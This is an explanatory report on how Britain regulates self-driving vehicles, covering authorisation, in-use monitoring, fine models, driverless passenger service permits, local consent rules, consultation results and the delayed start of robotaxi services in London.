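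The treaty provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals, so developers might not have to repeat the same technical assessment in every market. techUK's *Call for Evidence* (2026), a response to the government, asks ministers to write the regulation into British law for this purpose. A vehicle with UN approval would still need authorisation, because only authorisation settles where it may drive itself in Britain and which company is legally responsible for it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

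### Who will do what under the full Act

Lightwood's 125-question call for evidence of 2025–26 sets out the government's plans for the permanent system. The government had published no response by early June 2026, when the Welsh Government listed the submissions as still under review. A further consultation on the drafted framework was due in the second half of 2026, according to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*.

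The table shows which body the government proposed for each task and the main rules that it still had to write.

| Task | Proposed body | Main rules still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | VCA | Changes to approval requirements for self-driving designs |
| Authorisation | VCA | Requirements for vehicles and companies; procedure, fees and appeals |
| Operator licensing | No agency named | The licensing scheme and its conditions |
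| In-use monitoring | Probably DVSA and VCA, working with others | Information sharing; treatment of seized vehicles and evidence |
| Civil and regulatory sanctions | The in-use regulator | Maximum fines, including daily fines |
| Incident investigation | Independent statutory inspectors | Inspectors' functions and powers; protection of evidence |

The VCA would decide both type approval, which covers technical standards, and authorisation, but the two decisions would remain separate. The government asked how far evidence from type approval should count towards authorisation. Developers will have to prove the same things twice if little of it counts, but authorisation could add little further scrutiny if nearly all of it does.

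Software updates are a harder problem because one update can change how every car in a fleet drives. Requiring a new authorisation for each update would delay safety fixes, but without further checks a vehicle could gradually become quite different from the one the VCA assessed. The government asked when an update should require reauthorisation but did not propose a threshold. The case-by-case approach used for pilots would be difficult to maintain with many models on sale.

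The government also has to decide how much time a car must give a user-in-charge to take over. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds. The draft of the new UN regulation set no minimum and left manufacturers to choose a time and justify it. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but ten seconds may be more than someone needs on a quiet road and too little for someone absorbed in a film.

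For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the government is considering whether to allow remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers and brakes. This would go further than the advice allowed in pilots. The call for evidence raised three possible uses:

- moving a broken-down vehicle to a safe place;
- getting a vehicle past a situation that its driving system cannot handle;
- routinely driving part of a journey, such as the roads between a motorway and a freight depot.

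The last would make remote driving part of normal operations, so a delay or failure in the connection would matter far more often.

### Monitoring and penalties

Under the full Act, the in-use regulator would draw on companies' own reports, information from the police and highway authorities, camera footage and complaints from the public. It would not investigate every infraction. According to Lightwood's call for evidence, it would usually try advice and warnings before formal sanctions, and would consider how serious the incident was, what caused it and whether it had happened before.

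The size of the largest fines is still open. The government described three models from other industries:

- a percentage of turnover, such as the 10% limit in gas regulation;
- a fixed sum, such as the £2 million limit for some breaches of wireless telegraphy law;
- whichever is higher of a fixed sum and a percentage, such as £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in data protection law.

These would affect companies very differently. For a start-up with a turnover of £5 million, the gas model would cap a fine at £500,000, while the data protection model would allow £17.5 million, more than three times its turnover. For a group with a turnover of £50 billion, the gas model would allow £5 billion and the data protection model £2 billion, because its cap is the higher of £17.5 million and 4% of turnover. A fixed cap of £2 million would hardly matter to such a group. The definition of turnover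 is just as important, because a large foreign company starting out in Britain might have almost no British turnover.

Permit holders would have a separate limit. The options in the call for evidence ranged from £20,000 or less to more than £1 million.

### Independence and capacity

Combining several roles in the VCA would keep scarce expertise together, but it would also create a conflict of interest. If a vehicle that the VCA had approved and authorised later proved unsafe, the agency might have to help investigate its own decision.

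The independent inspectors are a partial safeguard. The in-use regulator would not be allowed to obtain their evidence, so that people could speak openly to inspectors without helping to build a case for a fine. However, the inspectors would be civil servants appointed by the Transport Secretary, and nobody would have to follow their recommendations to government, the police or industry. The government asked whether another body should review how the inspectors use their powers.

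As the Act stands, the statutory inspectors could not investigate pilot crashes, because their powers cover only incidents involving an authorised vehicle and pilot vehicles are only listed. After a pilot crash, the company would have to give its data to the VCA and DVSA and cooperate with the police, but there would be no equivalent of an air accident investigation to draw safety lessons. This could be the case for the first serious crash of a driverless car in Britain.

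The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to give Transport for London the power to issue passenger permits in the capital. Connick had already defended the DVSA's role, arguing that a national body provides expertise and consistent safety standards. He said the government had no plans to change the arrangements but would keep them under review.

The cost of this work is unclear. The government did not prepare an impact assessment for the call for evidence, and it asked respondents what extra skills, equipment and resources investigators would need. Regulations will set the fees for authorisation. The government has not yet introduced fees for passenger permits, so applicants do not pay towards the DVSA's work on their applications.

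## Permits for driverless passenger services

A special order and listing allow a company to run a driverless vehicle in a pilot. To carry passengers, the company can also apply for a passenger service permit. The DVSA has accepted applications since 15 May 2026. More than six months later, there was no public report that it had granted a permit.

### What a permit replaces

British law licenses passenger services by type. Taxis can pick people up in the street, private hire vehicles must be booked in advance, and buses and coaches are public service vehicles. Taxi and private hire drivers need licences, which depend on their character and health. A driverless car has no driver to license, so a company that uses the private hire system must keep a licensed driver in the driver's seat.

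Existing service categories are also difficult to apply to self-driving cars. Connick gives the example of a car club, which supplies a car for the customer to drive. If the car can drive itself to the customer's destination, the service is hard to tell apart from private hire.

Section 83 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* exempts permit holders from all three sets of laws, but only in the areas and vehicles that the permit covers. If a permitted car carried passengers outside its area, it would become subject to taxi and private hire law again.

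Permits are optional for now. Companies can still use ordinary licences, although the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), warns that these may be "difficult and cumbersome". The government expects no-user-in-charge operators to need a permit to carry passengers once the full Act applies.

*The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (SI 2026/439) set out the rules for permits. They cover bus-like services throughout Great Britain but taxi-like services only in England, because Scottish and Welsh ministers are responsible for taxi-like services in their own countries. For example, a company could apply to the DVSA to run a driverless bus in Glasgow, but not a driverless taxi.

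### How an application works

The company should first talk to the local authorities whose consent it will need. These talks are voluntary and have no time limit. They might cover the size of the fleet, where passengers will be picked up, what the cars will do between journeys and how the service fits local transport plans.

The company then applies to the DVSA, which assesses the proposed service while the VCA assesses whether the vehicle can drive itself. When the DVSA is content for the application to proceed, it asks for local consent in writing. A taxi-like service needs consent from every taxi and private hire licensing authority in whose area it may operate. A bus-like service needs consent only where a public body controls bus services through franchising. Transport for London (TfL) has both roles in the capital.

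Each authority has six weeks to reply, including the day of the request. If the DVSA asked on 7 December 2026, the period would end on 17 January 2027. An authority that does not reply in time, or refuses without giving written reasons, is treated as having consented. A refusal with written reasons ends the application. The Act provides no right of appeal against the refusal, although the company may be able to use the authority's own complaints procedure.

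An authority can answer the DVSA's request only with yes or no. If it would accept 50 cars but not 200, it has to negotiate the smaller number before the DVSA makes the request. It can base its decision on almost anything relevant, since the Act sets no criteria. Under the guidance, authorities do not need to assess whether vehicles drive safely, because the VCA and DVSA do that. Developers had worried that authorities would repeat those safety tests, and both developers and authorities asked for examples of reasonable and unreasonable grounds for refusal. The guidance suggests subjects to consider but does not specify which grounds would be unreasonable.

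The DVSA must also consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that the permit is likely to affect substantially. These bodies can influence the decision and the permit's conditions, but they cannot veto the permit. This applies to the London boroughs, which manage most of the capital's streets.

If all the necessary authorities consent, the DVSA makes the final decision. It must consider whether the service would improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled people. The permit specifies the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions.

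### How long a permit lasts

The regulations allow permits to last up to five years, the same maximum as for private hire operators' licences. During the pilot phase, the government intends to grant permits for about 12 to 18 months.

Suppose the DVSA grants an 18-month permit on 1 February 2027. The dates would be:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Permit begins | 1 February 2027 |
| Renewal window opens, six months before expiry | 31 January 2028 |
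| Renewal window closes, two months before expiry | 31 May 2028 |
| Permit expires | 31 July 2028 |
| Latest possible end if the renewal decision is delayed | 31 January 2032 |

If the company applies within the window and the DVSA has not decided by 31 July 2028, the permit continues until the DVSA decides. The last date in the table is the five-year limit. A company that already has a five-year permit does not get this extension, so a late decision could force it to stop the service. To avoid this, the government says companies should talk to local authorities well before they apply for renewal.

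This permit would still be running when the full Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027. Depending on the transitional rules, the company might then need to get its vehicles authorised partway through the permit.

The regulations do not specify whether renewing a permit requires fresh local consent. This matters because permits are so short, and renewal would be an authority's best opportunity to reconsider a service after seeing it operate. Consent is clearly required when the company asks to change its permit, for example to add vehicles, and the same six-week rule applies.

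### Suspension, review and data sharing

The DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit without the company's agreement on several grounds:

- The company breaks a permit condition or an undertaking.
- A material statement in its application was false, or something important that it said it expected does not happen.
- A vehicle commits a serious or repeated traffic infraction, or several vehicles commit similar ones.
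- There are serious safety concerns about a vehicle, or it is unroadworthy.
- A vehicle causes serious or repeated disruption to traffic, or unacceptably delays an emergency worker.
- Circumstances relevant to the permit have materially changed.

The ground on similar infractions suits vehicles that share software. If ten cars each made the same illegal turn once, no single car would have repeated an infraction, even though the fleet had an obvious fault.

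The DVSA must normally notify the company and the consenting authority, explain its reasons and consider their replies before it varies, suspends or withdraws a permit. In urgent cases it can suspend or temporarily vary the permit first and consider their replies afterwards, but it cannot withdraw a permit this way.

The consenting authority cannot suspend a service or withdraw its consent. One local authority objected that it might consider a problem urgent when the Transport Secretary did not. A technology developer worried instead that a sudden suspension could destroy a business. It asked for a definition of "urgent", a fast review and a right of appeal to a court. The regulations do not define the term and require the DVSA to reconsider only "as soon as reasonably practicable".

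A company can request an internal review within 28 days of most decisions, including refusals, suspensions and new conditions. The DVSA must acknowledge the request within 14 days and give an expected date for the result, but it has no fixed deadline for finishing the review. Respondents pointed out that taxi operators can appeal to a magistrates' court and that the Law Commissions had recommended appeals to a tribunal. The government considered internal review proportionate for early services and said it would learn from the pilots. The lack of a deadline is a weakness, because a slow review could use up much of an 18-month permit.

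Permit conditions can require a company to share data, and anyone who receives the data commits an offence by passing it on without legal authority. The regulations therefore list the permitted disclosures. Recipients can give anyone information about routes, fares and live vehicle locations. The Transport Secretary can publish factual information about safety incidents if that is in the public interest, and can give information to prosecutors and courts. Insurers wanted a guaranteed right to incident data, but the government left access to their contracts with permit holders.

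### The 2025 consultation

The government consulted on a draft of the regulations from 21 July to 28 September 2025. It received 169 responses, of which 84 came from individuals and 25 from local authorities. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) gives these results:

| Proposal | Number who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
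| Five-year maximum | 136 | 52% | 36% |
| Shorter permits at first | 137 | 63% | 28% |
| No application fee at first | 127 | 40% | 46% |
| Permit continues if a renewal decision is late | 131 | 47% | 38% |
| Suspension before representations in urgent cases | 125 | 81% | 9% |
| Internal review by the DVSA | 120 | 62% | 23% |
| Approach to information sharing | 132 | 78% | 12% |

The document's summary reports about 66% support for shorter first permits, but 86 out of 137 is 63%. Many opponents of the five-year maximum wanted permits of no more than a year because the technology is changing quickly.

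The consultation led to one change in the regulations. Ambulance, fire and police services can now pass each other information from permit holders that helps them respond safely to incidents, such as where to cut into a vehicle to free someone.

#### Fees

More respondents opposed free applications than supported them. A trade journal for the taxi and private hire sector thought it unfair that large multinationals would pay nothing while competing with operators who pay for their licences. Twelve of the 17 local authorities that answered disagreed with the proposal, mostly because they would have to pay for their own work on consent.

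The Department for Transport replied that it does not yet know what the scheme will cost to run. It plans to learn this from the pilots, consult on a fee structure, and introduce fees once the full Act applies. This is a reasonable answer on the DVSA's costs, but it does not help local authorities during the pilots. Later fees may not help them either, because the Act links fees to the national authority's costs and does not mention those of local authorities.

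#### Accessibility

Disability organisations and local authorities wanted companies to publish detailed evidence, such as how reliably automatic ramps work and how many disabled people use the service. Respondents also worried about people without smartphones and about whether vehicles would accommodate every type of wheelchair.

The government has set up an advisory panel on accessibility and promised best-practice guidance. Permit holders must publish reports on how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers. None of these measures requires a vehicle to be wheelchair accessible. A company could run a service that some disabled people cannot use and still comply with the reporting duty, unless the DVSA adds a stricter condition to its permit.

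#### Safeguarding

Drivers can protect passengers as well as endanger them. Many local authorities train taxi drivers to recognise signs of exploitation, and one asked how those signs would be spotted without a driver. Other respondents mentioned harassment between passengers, children travelling alone and strangers getting into an occupied car. They suggested cameras, panic buttons and live contact with staff.

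The government's firmest commitment is that safety drivers carrying passengers in trials of taxi-like services will need a taxi or private hire licence. They will therefore undergo the same criminal record and medical checks as other taxi and private hire drivers. Of the 140 people who answered, 94% had supported equivalent criminal record checks. Remote staff will initially need only basic checks.

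When no company staff are on board, the government relies on the operator's safeguarding plans and published reports, along with guidance that it will update after the pilots. Checks on safety drivers do not address the risks of having no driver in the vehicle.

#### Civil sanctions

One respondent asked why the government was introducing permits without the Act's civil sanctions. They argued that fines would encourage companies to follow the rules and would suit minor infractions, such as stopping in a yellow box junction. The government replied that it would introduce monetary penalties when it implemented the full Act.

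Until then, police and local authorities can still enforce traffic law, including by sending a penalty charge notice to the vehicle's registered keeper. This covers the yellow box junction, but not breaches of permit conditions that are not traffic offences, such as failing to publish an accessibility report.

### Scrutiny in the House of Lords

The regulations became law without a vote in Parliament. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) drew them to the special attention of the House of Lords on 22 May, a week after they took effect. The committee cannot amend or block regulations, but it can flag those it thinks deserve closer examination, for example because they are politically important or the government has explained them poorly.

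### Why London's first service does not use a permit

Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but under private hire licences. A licensed driver sits in each car, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. Transport for London had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly.

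The day after the launch, Popa reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In mid-October, Wright (2026) found in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the three prospective operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and the taxi app Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu) had formally applied to the DVSA. On 1 November, the Uber and Wayve cars still had drivers, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). No formal application, consent or permit in London had been publicly reported by early December.

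The industry had expected faster progress. In July, techUK (2026) said that London would have self-driving passenger services that year if TfL approved them. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. The private hire route also gives companies a reason to wait, since they can gain experience and customers with a driver on board before they have to meet the pilot scheme's requirements.

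### The London Assembly's report

The London Assembly Transport Committee reported on 12 October 2026 that it had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome driverless passenger services. The committee had doubts about American safety results, and heard that the vehicles hesitate and make unexpected manoeuvres, which could cause danger and congestion. The vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible. The committee also heard no convincing plans to protect passengers who are assaulted, coerced or taken ill.

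Private hire drivers told the committee that they feared for their livelihoods, and the committee wants TfL to seek funding to help them through the change. It also recommends that TfL require companies to share data and monitor how far their cars travel empty. In a YouGov survey for the committee, 42% of Londoners opposed introducing driverless taxis and 29% supported it.

TfL is drafting guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but had given the committee no publication date. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL cannot attach conditions to a permit and has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

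TfL still has considerable influence before it consents, because a reasoned refusal would end the application. It could insist that a company write a fleet limit or a cap on empty mileage into its proposal, and ask the DVSA to make these conditions of the permit. A breach would then be grounds for suspending the permit. But only the DVSA could enforce the conditions, and TfL could not force it to act.

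The committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full Act applies. Wright reports that Andy Burnham's government, which replaced Keir Starmer's, seems uneasy about the pace of the rollout. Wright also thinks Burnham's support for devolution could make him sympathetic to the committee's case.

The DVSA can already meet the request to limit fleets by using permit conditions. The request to transfer the power to issue permits would probably require amending the Act, because section 89 lets ministers give permit functions only to traffic commissioners, the officials who license bus and lorry operators.
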